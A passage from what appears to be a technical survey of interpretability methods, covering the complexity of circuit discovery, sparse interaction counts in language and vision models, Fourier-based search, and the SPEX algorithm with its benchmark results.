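Similar hardness results apply to the search for circuits inside a network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many questions about circuits in multilayer networks. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output when all the others are removed. Finding one below a given size is NP-complete if it only has to work on one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to work on all of them. The two cases differ because a circuit can be checked on one input by running it once, whereas checking it on all inputs requires another search. Counting the sufficient circuits is #P-hard in both cases. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee even a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum size.

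Some weaker goals can be achieved quickly. One is finding neurons that respond strongly to every example in one given set and weakly to every example in another. Another is finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit for a single input, which works and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, but may include any number of useless ones. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods, which delete components one at a time and keep each deletion that does little harm, find roughly this kind of circuit. That would explain why these methods produce interesting circuits that still contain superfluous parts or fail on new inputs.

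Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a neat example of how deleting one component at a time goes wrong. Their toy network has two yes/no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. It combines the components by exclusive-or, so identical ones cancel in pairs:

- v₁ outputs x₂
- v₂ and v₃ each output x₁
- v₄ and v₅ each output x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ always outputs 0

The whole network outputs x₂. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} also outputs x₂, and it is minimal under single deletions because removing any one member breaks it. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which outputs x₂ on its own. The circuit {v₂, v₄} outputs x₂ and no proper subset of it does, but it has twice as many members as the smallest circuit, {v₁}.

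Stronger guarantees require more checks. For a network of 1,000 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes on the order of ten checks, while finding a circuit from which no single component can be removed may take up to about a million. Hadad and colleagues ran these checks with verification software, which can prove that a circuit stays close to the full network across a continuous range of inputs. They tested standard vision models that are small by current standards, like the networks that exact methods generally handle.

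### Long lists and lists that are hard to find

These results mix two obstacles that call for different remedies. The first is that some lists are too long to write down. For example, suppose a single neuron has 21 yes/no inputs and answers yes if at least 11 are on. When all 21 are on, any 11 of them form a sufficient reason, and no smaller set does, so this one decision has 352,716 minimal sufficient reasons. With 101 inputs and a threshold of 51, there are about 2 × 10^29.

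No algorithm could list all the entries in a reasonable time, even if P equaled NP, because the list takes too long to write out. Yet this neuron is easy to understand. Anyone can produce a single entry immediately, and the rule "at least 11 of the 21" replaces the entire list. As with parity, the difficulty comes from the unit chosen for the list.

Other lists are short but hard to find, and Zhang's list of interactions can be one of them. Barceló and colleagues prove that ReLU neurons can imitate AND, OR and NOT, so any logical formula can quickly be turned into an equivalent network. Each variable becomes an input part that is true when present and false when masked. The interactions reproduce the network's output on every masked input. So if the formula is false when all its variables are false, the interactions are all zero exactly when no combination of values makes it true. A fast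 method for telling whether a network's list of interactions is empty would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. Even when the list is empty, an analyst may have no quick way to confirm it.

Describing the network in a better unit doesn't remove this obstacle, because "it answers no to every input" is already about as simple as a description can be. Information about how the network was made would help, for instance from a person who planted a trigger in it. Testing alone may not be enough, since cryptographic theory shows that, under standard assumptions, some networks can contain behaviour that no efficient test will reveal.

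### Whether trained networks are this hard

These results concern worst cases. The networks in the proofs are built to encode graphs and formulas, and nobody would expect training on photographs or text to produce one. NP-hardness rules out a fast method that works on every network, but it leaves open a method that works on nearly all the networks people train. Satisfiability is also NP-hard, yet solvers for it often do well on practical problems. Adolfi and colleagues point out that one can translate questions about circuits on a single input into satisfiability problems and use those solvers, an option that isn't available for circuits that must work on all inputs.

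They also accept that trained networks might have a convenient structure, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because current circuit-finding methods often give unfaithful or inconsistent results. This seems like fairly weak evidence, because a shortcut method can fail even on an easy problem.

Considering only realistic inputs can make a model harder to explain, because it requires a way to identify those inputs. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that if a multilayer network is used to identify them, explaining even a much simpler model generally becomes as hard as explaining a multilayer network.

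More precisely, the worst-case reply is that a hard problem can become easy when some quantity is small. In vertex cover, for example, whether k guards are enough can be decided in time proportional to 2^k times the size of the museum, and for 20 guards 2^k is about a million. Complexity theorists call such problems fixed-parameter tractable. The clique problem, the problem of deciding whether some k people in a group all know each other, doesn't seem to be. The obvious method tries every set of k people, and there are about 3 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 people from 1,000.

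Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small sufficient circuit is at least as hard as the clique problem, by reducing clique to it. The search stays hard even when the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs and small weights, and the circuit itself is small. It becomes tractable if the total number of neurons is small, which is also the case when depth and width are both small. This mostly means that one can try every subset of the neurons, which is feasible for twenty neurons, with about a million subsets, but not for a few hundred.

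Depth makes some difference. Barceló and colleagues show that finding the smallest change to an input that flips the answer is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, given a plausible conjecture and a limit on the precision of the weights. They also show that the problem is still hard with 6 layers.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is also hard to decide whether a ReLU network's output ever rises above zero, which is about the simplest safety check. Having few inputs isn't enough to make this problem fixed-parameter tractable, and neither is having few layers. Even a network with a single number as its input can be hard to check if it is deep enough. If the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed, checking the regions one by one takes polynomial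 time, but the exponent grows with the product of the two. Under a standard conjecture about satisfiability, no method can do substantially better. Exceptions include testing whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives two inputs the same output, which is tractable when there are few inputs.

Limiting a network's width helps more than limiting its depth in at least one case. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied Shapley values for networks whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. Computing these values exactly remains hard when the number of layers is fixed, but takes polynomial time when the layers are narrow. It becomes fixed-parameter tractable if each neuron also needs only a few matching inputs to switch on. Large language models have layers thousands of neurons wide, so this result doesn't cover them. Limiting the number of trees helps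 in a similar way for collections of decision trees that vote on an answer. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that, when this number is fixed, one can find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed in polynomial time, although finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a single tree.

A known structure can also help when no single quantity is small. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, asks which inputs a model can lose without any of its answers changing. For a model given as a general logical circuit, confirming that even one input is dispensable is coNP-complete. But Simas also examined a decision tree that recognises digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 of the blocks were enough to reproduce every answer. Over all 4.3 billion possible combinations of block values, the tree needs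 15, and for each of the four extra blocks Simas found a pair of combinations that proves the tree needs it. This didn't require running the tree 4.3 billion times, because each path through it covers a simple box of combinations with a single answer, and comparing the boxes was enough.

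## Experiments that try every mask on about ten input parts

When an input has only ten parts, researchers can run the network on all 1,024 masked versions and count the interactions, so worst-case hardness no longer matters. Quanshi Zhang's group has published such counts for several years. Its August 2026 paper covers language models, image classifiers and a network that recognises 3D shapes.

### The August 2026 experiments

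The language models were Qwen2.5 in five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Microsoft's Phi-4, and several smaller models that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model (trained on R1's outputs). The researchers used 100 sentences on topics such as monetary policy and public health. They treated each one as follows:

1. They picked ten meaningful words or phrases by hand as the input parts. All the other words stayed visible throughout.
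2. To mask a part, they replaced its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model) with a baseline embedding meant to carry no information.
3. They ran the model on every masked version and recorded its score for a single token, the one it predicts next. The score is the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when the token's probability p is 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%.
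4. They fitted AND and OR interactions as described earlier, minimising the total effect within a fixed tolerance.

The image experiments used four standard classifiers and 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet category. The parts were the ten most active blocks in a five-by-five grid laid over the activations of an early layer. The 3D network, PointNet, classified 100 motorbikes, each a cloud of points divided into nine parts such as the seat and the front wheel. Masking a part meant moving its points to the centre of the cloud.

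The average number of salient interactions per input, meaning those with an effect larger than the tolerance, ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 depending on the network. An input with ten parts has 2,046 possible AND and OR interactions, and one with nine parts has 1,022. The lists of salient interactions were about as short for large models as for small ones.

The researchers then kept only the 100 largest interactions for each input, added a constant to centre the errors, and got the R² of 0.997 mentioned earlier, with little variation between models. The typical error is then about 5% of the output's standard deviation across masks. But the errors may be spread unevenly, and if all the error for one input fell on a single mask, the prediction for that mask would be off by 1.75 standard deviations.

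### The 2023 counts

*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) had already found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input in small networks trained on tables, digits, faces and 3D shapes. That year, Ren and colleagues tested three language models alongside their theorem. They took 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension passages, used ten words in each as the input parts, and counted only AND interactions.

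| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that satisfy monotonicity | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Interactions per sentence | 28.7 | 50.5 | 30.1 |
| Upper bound from the theorem | 197.8 | 293.2 | 184.2 |
| Interactions when monotonicity holds | 29.1 | 50.7 | 30.2 |
| Interactions when it fails | 42.7 | 79.7 | 65.9 |

The bound, calculated with the cap of 9 discussed earlier, is about six or seven times the real count, and both are well below the 1,023 possible interactions. Counts varied widely around these averages. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation was 52, nearly twice the mean, so some sentences must have had much longer lists.

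Sentences that fail monotonicity have longer lists, but the lists are still fairly short. This is consistent with the theorem's conditions being sufficient but not necessary.

The monotonicity figures probably overstate how often the condition holds for ordinary text. Ren and colleagues discarded sentences unless the full version scored higher than the fully masked version by a set margin of 1, 2 or 3 units of log odds, depending on the model. This filter removes every sentence that scores lower in full than fully masked, and all such sentences violate monotonicity. The researchers also dropped sentences for which the model predicted a word like "the" or "a", although such words make up much of what a language model writes. Zhang and colleagues report that monotonicity and smoothness, the two conditions in the 2026 theorem, both hold for most inputs across their networks.

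The counts from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the threshold. Both 2023 papers count an interaction if its effect exceeds 5% of the largest effect for the same input, so one very large effect can make the list look short. If the largest effect is 10 and 200 others are 0.4 in size, the list has one entry, even though the other 200 could add up to 80. The 2026 threshold, 2% of the average gap between whole and fully masked inputs, doesn't have this problem. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* allows a tolerance of 1% of each prompt's own gap and reports 50 to 150 interactions per prompt.

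### What a simpler model or an untrained network would score

Zhang and colleagues compare their counts with 2^11, roughly the number of possible AND and OR interactions together, which makes the lists look shorter than they are. A fairer comparison is with 1,023, the most entries any list for ten parts needs, since AND interactions alone can match any function.

An average of 79 is still small next to 1,023, but a network can have a short list without doing anything sophisticated. If it only added up a separate score for each part, the list would have ten entries and an R² of 1. If it also scored pairs, 55 entries would be enough. The natural control is to fit a model that has only single parts and pairs to the same masked outputs and measure how well it fits. Zhang and colleagues do not report this control alongside their counts. Such a model might fit well, since Ren and colleagues found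 that interactions among many parts were usually close to zero in their three language models.

A good score for the simple model would mean that the network behaves simply when someone masks parts of one input. That wouldn't make the longer list wrong, but it is a more modest finding than the emergence of symbolic logic. Li and Zhang partly recognise this issue, since they treat networks that collapse into linear models as a separate, extreme case.

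An untrained network would be another useful control. If it also had a short list, sparsity would have little to do with what a network learns. The closest evidence is from 2024, when Ren and colleagues tracked interactions through training in image, text and 3D networks. Before training, when the parameters were random, medium-order interactions dominated. Early training removed most of these and strengthened the low-order ones. Later, as the networks began to overfit, higher-order interactions grew again.

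*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models the untrained case by drawing every interaction's effect from the same bell curve. The total strength at each order is then proportional to the number of possible interactions of that order, so with ten parts, about two thirds of it falls at orders four to six. Taken literally, this model implies that more than 85% of the AND interactions would pass the 5% threshold, which would make the list very long. If untrained networks did have lists this long, that would be good evidence that training creates the sparsity. But both papers plot total strength by order, not the number of interactions, and Cheng and colleagues describe the untrained network as having "a few noise interactions". Counting the interactions that pass the same threshold before and after training would settle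 this.

### How the choice of parts and masks shapes the list

In the 2026 image experiments, only ten of the 25 blocks could be masked, so 60% of the grid stayed visible even in the "fully masked" picture. In the text experiments, every word outside the chosen ten stayed in place. The list therefore describes how the ten parts matter against a fixed background. Any interactions with that background are included in the parts' listed effects but not shown separately.

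In the earlier phrase "not bad film", for example, "bad" has an effect of −2 and the pair "not" and "bad" has an effect of +3.5 when all three words are parts. If an analyst leaves "not" in the background, the list contains only one effect, +1.5 for "bad". This list matches the network on every mask, but a reader would think the network treats "bad" as praise.

Choosing content words by hand makes this more likely, because the words people leave out tend to be short function words. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* removes articles, prepositions and conjunctions before picking ten of the remaining words. That seems a sensible way to save computation, but it removes words like "if" and "unless", which can change what a prompt asks for.

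The size of the parts seems to matter less. Ren and colleagues enlarged the patches on handwritten digits from 3×3 pixels to 5×5 and 7×7, and the interactions stayed sparse.

Experimenters must also choose the baseline value. Li and Zhang used the average value for tables and face images, and zero (black) for digits. No baseline is neutral in every respect. With a black baseline, for example, masking a region that is already black changes nothing, so no interaction can include that region, even though the empty space on the left of a 3 helps distinguish it from an 8.

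Masking also produces text that rarely appears in language models' training data. Of the 1,024 masked versions of a prompt, about 95% lack three or more of the ten main words, and the list has to match the model's outputs on all of them. A high R² therefore mostly shows that the list predicts the model's outputs on damaged text. If the model processes such text differently from ordinary prompts, some of the interactions may reflect how it handles missing words.

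Each list explains the score of one token. A reply of 200 tokens would need 200 lists and about 205,000 runs of the model, even if only ten input parts vary. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* acknowledges that its interactions may not capture multi-step reasoning or long answers. The fitting takes only 30 to 60 seconds of ordinary processor time per prompt.

### Whether the same interactions recur

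Even a short and accurate list might not describe how the network works. Ren and colleagues noted in 2024 that when an explanation imitates a network with a simpler model, matching outputs can't fully guarantee matching inference patterns. Li and Zhang considered whether interactions are "just a mathematical transformation". They argued that if the interactions represent something the network has learned, the same ones should appear for different inputs and in different networks, and should usually push the output in the same direction.

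Zhang and colleagues tested the first of these in 2026 on two tasks whose inputs always have the same parts. In one, a classifier detected eyeglasses in photographs from the CelebA collection. The researchers divided each of 50 faces with glasses into nine parts, such as the nose and the left eye. The other task used PointNet and its 100 motorbikes from the ShapeNet collection. For each task, the researchers made a dictionary of the 100 interactions that were most often salient. On average, it contained 83.0% of a face's salient interactions and 68.7% of a motorbike's.

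This is a step from a local list towards a global one, since a single dictionary serves many inputs. But the dictionary records only which sets of parts matter, not their effects, which can differ between inputs. It also needs to be compared with a dictionary built without any knowledge of the network. With nine parts, there are 90 AND and OR interactions that involve one or two parts, enough to fill most of a 100-entry dictionary. If most salient interactions are of low order, that dictionary might also cover a large share of them. The method also depends on inputs with matching parts, such as the front wheels of different motorbikes, whereas the fourth words of different sentences don't correspond in this way.

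For language models, the group instead gave two models the same prompt and compared their lists. The group counts an interaction as shared if it is salient in both models and its effect has the same sign in both. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with one DeepSeek distillation and Phi-4 with another. They found that single parts and pairs were shared most, but drew no strong conclusions about interactions among eight or more parts because there were so few.

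*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* gives numbers for a wider range of models, but with only 20 prompts from each of two text collections. Two models shared between 2 and 22 interactions per prediction, while 58 to 78 were not shared. By chance, two lists of 80 drawn from all 2,046 possible interactions would share about three, one or two of them with matching signs. If both lists contained only interactions among up to three parts, they would share about 18 by chance, nine of them with matching signs. The shared interactions also had much stronger effects on average than the others, which is better evidence than the counts because random overlap wouldn't by itself explain it.

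The paper also reports that interactions shared between pairs of the more advanced models account for 61% to 77% of the prediction score. This figure compares net effects, after positive and negative interactions cancel. For example, if the shared interactions add up to +6 and the others are +10 and −8, the shared ones account for 6/(6 + 2) = 75% of the score but only a quarter of the total strength. Most of a model's list can therefore be unique to that model even when the percentage is high.

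Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they changed only the training data. They split a set of labelled images in half and trained a copy of the same image network on each half. An interaction counted as generalisable if it was salient in both copies. For single parts, more than 70% of the total effect was generalisable, but for interactions among six parts the share was 32.75%. Across interactions among any number of parts, it was 42.7% for positive effects and 31.6% for negative ones.

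Cheng and colleagues used this pattern to study overfitting and found that training a network for too long, adding noise to its parameters and making small adversarial changes to its input all mainly add medium-order interactions. They describe this as a general trend that can't be used to predict whether a particular interaction will generalise. Two other 2026 papers apply the same method. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* examines fine-tuning, and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* examines the removal of parameters. Both use the same kind of fit, so their results are also biased towards short lists.

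The poorly generalising interactions still matter to someone checking a particular network. They affect that network's output, and the person may be looking for quirks that no other network shares.

### Small changes to the prompt

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a list depends on details that shouldn't matter. They gave 50 open models, including one with 72 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in things like capital letters and separators. They used the words of the question and its answers as the input parts and did not mask the formatting.

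In one question, the model had to pick which of four animals does not lay eggs. The question's nine words and the four answers made 13 input parts, giving 8,192 masked versions. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the format switched the model from the correct answer to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

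Across all the questions, when a format change altered a model's answer, about half of the salient interactions changed sign. Another 42.6% to 47.4% kept their sign but more than doubled or shrank by more than half, and only 2.7% to 6.8% were roughly stable. Even when the answer stayed the same, most salient interactions were unstable.

Qin and colleagues also score each model on a scale where 0 means no interaction changes and 2 means every interaction reverses sign. The most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27, the same score as if every effect had grown or shrunk about 4.5-fold. Larger models, fine-tuned models and prompts with worked examples gave more stable lists. Most of the improvement came from low-order interactions, which were already the most stable.

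These results suggest that the lists are more local than one would expect from tests on all 2^n masks. A list may match a model on all 8,192 masked versions of a question but mostly fail to describe the same model once the question's capitalisation changes. That makes it hard to see the individual interactions, at least the high-order ones, as the model's basic rules.

Qin and colleagues attribute the instability to the models, and they are probably partly right, since the answers themselves sometimes change. But some of the instability may come from the method. The split between AND and OR interactions is not unique, and the researchers fit it separately for each format, so a tiny difference in the outputs could produce a different list that fits equally well. Repeating the analysis with AND interactions alone, which have only one solution, would help separate the two explanations. The study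 isn't an independent check on the Shanghai group's method, because its corresponding author, Wen Shen, co-wrote the 2023 theorem paper.

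## Searching for interactions in long inputs by sampling

Trying every mask becomes impractical somewhere past twenty input parts. A two-page document split into 1,000 words has 2^1000 masked versions, or about 10^301. Considering only small interactions still leaves too many, because 1,000 parts form about 166 million sets of three and 8 trillion sets of five. Researchers instead run the model on thousands of masks and try to infer which interactions matter. They mostly search for Fourier coefficients, which suit sampling better than Harsanyi interactions do.

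### The Fourier expansion over masks

For any set T of input parts, let χ_T(S) be +1 if a mask that keeps the parts in S keeps an even number of T's members, and −1 if it keeps an odd number. This is a parity function. One can write any network's output over the masks as a weighted sum of parity functions:

v(x_S) = Σ over all T of F(T) · χ_T(S).

The weight F(T) is the Fourier coefficient of T, and it equals the average of v(x_S) · χ_T(S) over all 2^n masks.

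In the phrase "not bad film", the output was 0 with both "not" and "bad" masked, −0.5 with only "not" visible, −2 with only "bad" visible and 1 with both visible. The coefficients are −0.375 for the empty set (the average output), −0.625 for "not", +0.125 for "bad" and +0.875 for the pair. When both words are visible, the two single-word terms change sign and the pair's term doesn't, so the sum is −0.375 + 0.625 − 0.125 + 0.875 = 1, which matches the output with both visible.

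Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the formula that turns these coefficients into Harsanyi interactions:

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ over all T ⊇ S of F(T).

For the pair, this is 4 × 0.875 = 3.5, as before.

The Harsanyi interaction of a pair depends on only four outputs, all from inputs in which everything outside the pair is masked. If an analyst masks each of 1,000 words with a coin flip, those four inputs will almost certainly never come up. A Fourier coefficient, by contrast, is an average over all masks, so any random sample of masks helps to estimate it, and small irregularities in the outputs stay small. Kang and colleagues had previously searched for Harsanyi interactions directly, in *Learning to Understand*, and report that this method fails in practice because the transform amplifies noise.

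### A short list in one basis can be a long list in another

The choice between the two kinds of term (each called a basis) also determines which networks have short lists. Parity is the extreme case in favor of Fourier terms, because its Fourier list has only two entries while its Harsanyi list includes every possible interaction.

An AND of n parts, by contrast, has 2^n terms, each of size 2^(−n). Its output is 1 if all its parts are present and 0 otherwise, so it is a product with one factor per part. Each factor is (1 − χ)/2, where χ is that part's parity function, and multiplying out the product gives the 2^n terms. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees*, show by symmetry that any set containing a part outside the AND has a coefficient of zero, so the rest of the input adds no terms.

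| Rule on an input with ten parts | Harsanyi terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of parts present odd? | 1,023 | 2 |
| Are all ten present? | 1 | 1,024, each of size 1/1,024 |
| Is at least one present? | 1,023 | 1,024, all of size 1/1,024 except the constant |
| Are parts 1, 2 and 3 all present? | 1 | 8, each of size 1/8 |

The last row shows why the choice of basis often makes little difference. An interaction among k parts becomes at most 2^k terms in the other basis, so a network with a few dozen interactions among at most three parts has a fairly short list in either basis. The two lists can differ greatly in length when interactions involve many parts.

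A list of if-then rules is different again, because writing the parity of n parts as an OR of ANDs takes exactly 2^(n−1) rules (the proof is an exercise in O'Donnell's 2021 textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*). For ten parts, that is 512 rules, each involving all ten. So the claim that a network's interactions are sparse means little unless it specifies the kind of interaction.

### Finding every large coefficient

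*Learning Decision Trees Using the Fourier Spectrum* (Kushilevitz and Mansour, 1993) gives a method for finding all the large Fourier coefficients without computing the others. The method is close to the Goldreich–Levin theorem, a 1989 result in cryptography, and people often use the two names interchangeably.

The search relies on the fact that few coefficients can be large. The squares of all the coefficients add up to the average squared output. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, that average is at most 1, so at most 1/θ² coefficients can have a size of θ or more. For θ = 0.1 the limit is 100, however long the input is.

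Rubinfeld and Peng (2026), in *Lecture 18*, present the search as a tree with aggressive pruning:

1. Describe each set T by n yes/no decisions: does it contain part 1, does it contain part 2, and so on. The decisions form a tree with 2^n endpoints, one for each coefficient.
2. After the first k decisions, define the energy of the current branch as the sum of the squares of all the coefficients that are still reachable.
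3. Estimate that energy by sampling. Choose a random mask for the undecided parts and two independent random masks for the decided ones. Run the network on both combinations and multiply the outputs. Flip the sign if one combination keeps an odd number of the parts chosen for T so far and the other keeps an even number. The average over many such pairs of runs is the energy.
4. If the estimate is below ¾θ², abandon the branch. Otherwise, make the next decision both ways and continue.
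5. At each endpoint, estimate the coefficient itself and keep it if it is at least ¾θ in size.

The third step works because averaging over the decided parts cancels every coefficient that conflicts with the decisions so far. Using two independent masks for those parts gives the square of what remains.

Take "not bad film" again, with θ = 0.5, so that the search abandons any branch with an energy below about 0.19. The sets that contain "not" have an energy of 0.625² + 0.875² = 1.16, and those that omit it have 0.375² + 0.125² = 0.16. The search abandons the second branch. Within the first, both decisions about "bad" survive, with energies of 0.39 and 0.77, and every set that contains "film" has an energy of zero. The search ends with "not" and the pair "not" and "bad", which are the only two coefficients above 0.5. (The outputs in this example go below −1, which changes the limit on the number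 of large coefficients but not the procedure.)

With high probability, the search returns every coefficient of size θ or more and none smaller than θ/2. The number of runs is polynomial in n and 1/θ, because only about 2/θ² branches can survive at each level. This guarantee doesn't assume that the network is sparse. But the number of runs can still be very large. With 1,000 parts and θ = 0.1, up to 200 branches can survive at each of 1,000 levels, and standard sampling bounds allow for several trillion runs in total.

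The search also has to choose its masks, since the two masks in each pair must agree on the undecided parts. Rubinfeld and Peng note that nobody knows an efficient way to find the large coefficients from uniformly random masks alone. The older low-degree algorithm does use random masks. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that this algorithm estimates every coefficient up to some order. For sets of five among 1,000 parts, that means trillions of estimates.

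### Which networks a list of large coefficients describes

Finding the large coefficients is useful only if the small ones don't add up to much. One condition that ensures this is a low total weight L, the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz show that keeping only the coefficients of size ε/L or more leaves a mean squared error of at most ε, and that there are at most L²/ε of them. The error bound holds because each omitted coefficient is smaller than ε/L in size, so the sum of their squares is at most ε/L times the sum of their sizes, which is at most L.

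Small decision trees meet this condition. Each path through a tree is an AND of conditions, with a total weight of at most 1, and exactly one path applies to any input. A tree with m leaves therefore has a total weight of at most m. Trevisan and Etesami (2005) conclude in *Notes for Lecture 9* that one can learn such a tree to any desired accuracy by setting θ to the allowed error rate divided by 2m. If the tree is also shallow, with depth d, its nonzero coefficients are at least 2^(−d) in size, so a search at that threshold recovers it exactly.

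A fairly short list can also approximate some rules whose total weight is high. Consider a rule that answers yes if parts 1 and 2 are both present, or parts 3 and 4, and so on. Trevisan and Etesami point out that rules of this general form, an OR of ANDs, can have a total weight that grows exponentially with n. O'Donnell proves that if each AND has at most w conditions, a fairly short list still approximates the rule well on average. The number of coefficients needed depends on w and the allowed error but not on n. Even for a simple rule, an exact list can therefore be far longer than a list with a small average error.

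### SPEX

Running a language model trillions of times is impractical. SPEX (Spectral Explainer), a method from a Berkeley group, needs only tens of thousands of runs because it assumes that few coefficients are large and that each of these involves few parts of the input. It borrows its mask patterns from error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some symbols arrive wrong. The connection to error-correcting codes predates SPEX. According to *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025), the Goldreich–Levin algorithm is itself a decoder for a corrupted codeword.

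SPEX starts by deliberately mixing coefficients, which engineers call aliasing. If every mask in a sample keeps or drops two parts together, we can calculate the sum of certain coefficients from the outputs, but not their individual values. Kang and colleagues draw eight random patterns of parts and combine them in all 2^8 = 256 ways to make the masks. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, and each of the 2^n coefficients contributes to exactly one of them. If only a few dozen coefficients are large, most of the large ones will be in a sum with no other large coefficient.

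The analyst then has to work out which coefficient that is. SPEX does this by repeating the 256 runs with a fixed set of parts switched, from kept to masked or the reverse. The term for T changes sign if the switched set contains an odd number of T's members, so each repeat shows whether that number is odd or even. Switching each part separately would take 1,000 repeats for 1,000 parts. If T had only one member, ten repeats would be enough. The analyst would number the parts in binary and use one repeat for each digit position, switching every part whose number has a 1 there. The sign changes would then give the number of the part in T.

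For larger sets, SPEX takes its questions from a BCH code, a type of code once common in digital communications. About t·log n repeats can identify a set of up to t parts, and Kang and colleagues use t = 5. The code also tolerates some misread signs, which occur when the smaller coefficients in a sum together outweigh the large one. But the basic decoder is certain to succeed only if the set's members and the misread signs total no more than five, so success is not guaranteed for an interaction among six or more parts.

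In the last stage, called message passing, the researchers group the coefficients in three independent ways. When they identify a coefficient in one grouping, they subtract it from the sums that contain it in all three. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so that they can identify it too. They repeat this until they find no more.

For an input with n parts, the computation needed to find s coefficients with at most d parts each grows roughly as s·d·n, compared with n^d for methods that consider every set of up to d parts. The number of model runs grows much more slowly with n, from 21,504 for an input with 12 to 36 parts to 43,008 for one with about 1,000 to 2,000.

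SPEX has no counterpart to the Kushilevitz–Mansour guarantee. Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis to future work and report that the published algorithm they started from fails on all the problems in their paper. They acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the network isn't sparse.

### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. DistilBERT, a small model, rated the sentiment of film reviews. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters, answered questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP, which requires counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage. The parts were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two tasks. For the question-answering tasks, the output measured how likely the model was to repeat its original answer. The R² figures come from 10,000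 random masks per input.

| Task | Parts | Terms in SPEX list | R², SPEX | R², single parts and pairs | R², single parts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Sentiment | 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | | 0.59 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 36 | 0.55 | | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
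| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 79 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | | 0.53 |

The perfect score for the shortest reviews is close to a result from full enumeration, because an input with 8 to 11 parts has at most 2,048 masks and SPEX's settings specify 16,128 runs. The scores for long inputs are much lower than the 0.997 from the ten-part experiments. An R² of 0.71 means that the typical error is 54% of the output's standard deviation, and at 0.55 it is 67%. The lists for long inputs are useful summaries of what matters, but they are far from exhaustive.

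The columns for simpler models provide a control that the ten-part experiments lacked. Adding pairs to single parts improves the fit a great deal, which shows that the networks combine words and sentences. Adding larger sets usually helps little. The clear exception is HotpotQA with 8 to 15 sentences, where R² rises from 0.63 with pairs to 0.77 with triples and 0.84 with sets of four. This makes sense because its answers depend on facts from several sentences.

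The lists also get shorter as the inputs get longer. For the longest reviews, SPEX lists fewer terms than there are words. The fit gets worse at the same time, so SPEX may be missing more coefficients on these harder problems. The short lists are therefore not good evidence that the model uses a simple rule for long reviews.

Human labels provide some evidence that doesn't depend on predicting masked outputs. In HotpotQA, they mark the sentences needed to answer each question, and SPEX's top interactions matched them better than those of rival methods. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked pieces of text without saying how they combine, so agreement with the labels can't confirm that the interactions are right.

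A more convincing test used a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still answered wrongly 92% of the time. The standard Shapley method attributed the errors to the word "trolley", but *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect. SPEX attributed the errors to a joint effect of both uses of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would also have been a useful check, since those two words might be enough on their own.

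### ProxySPEX and nested interactions

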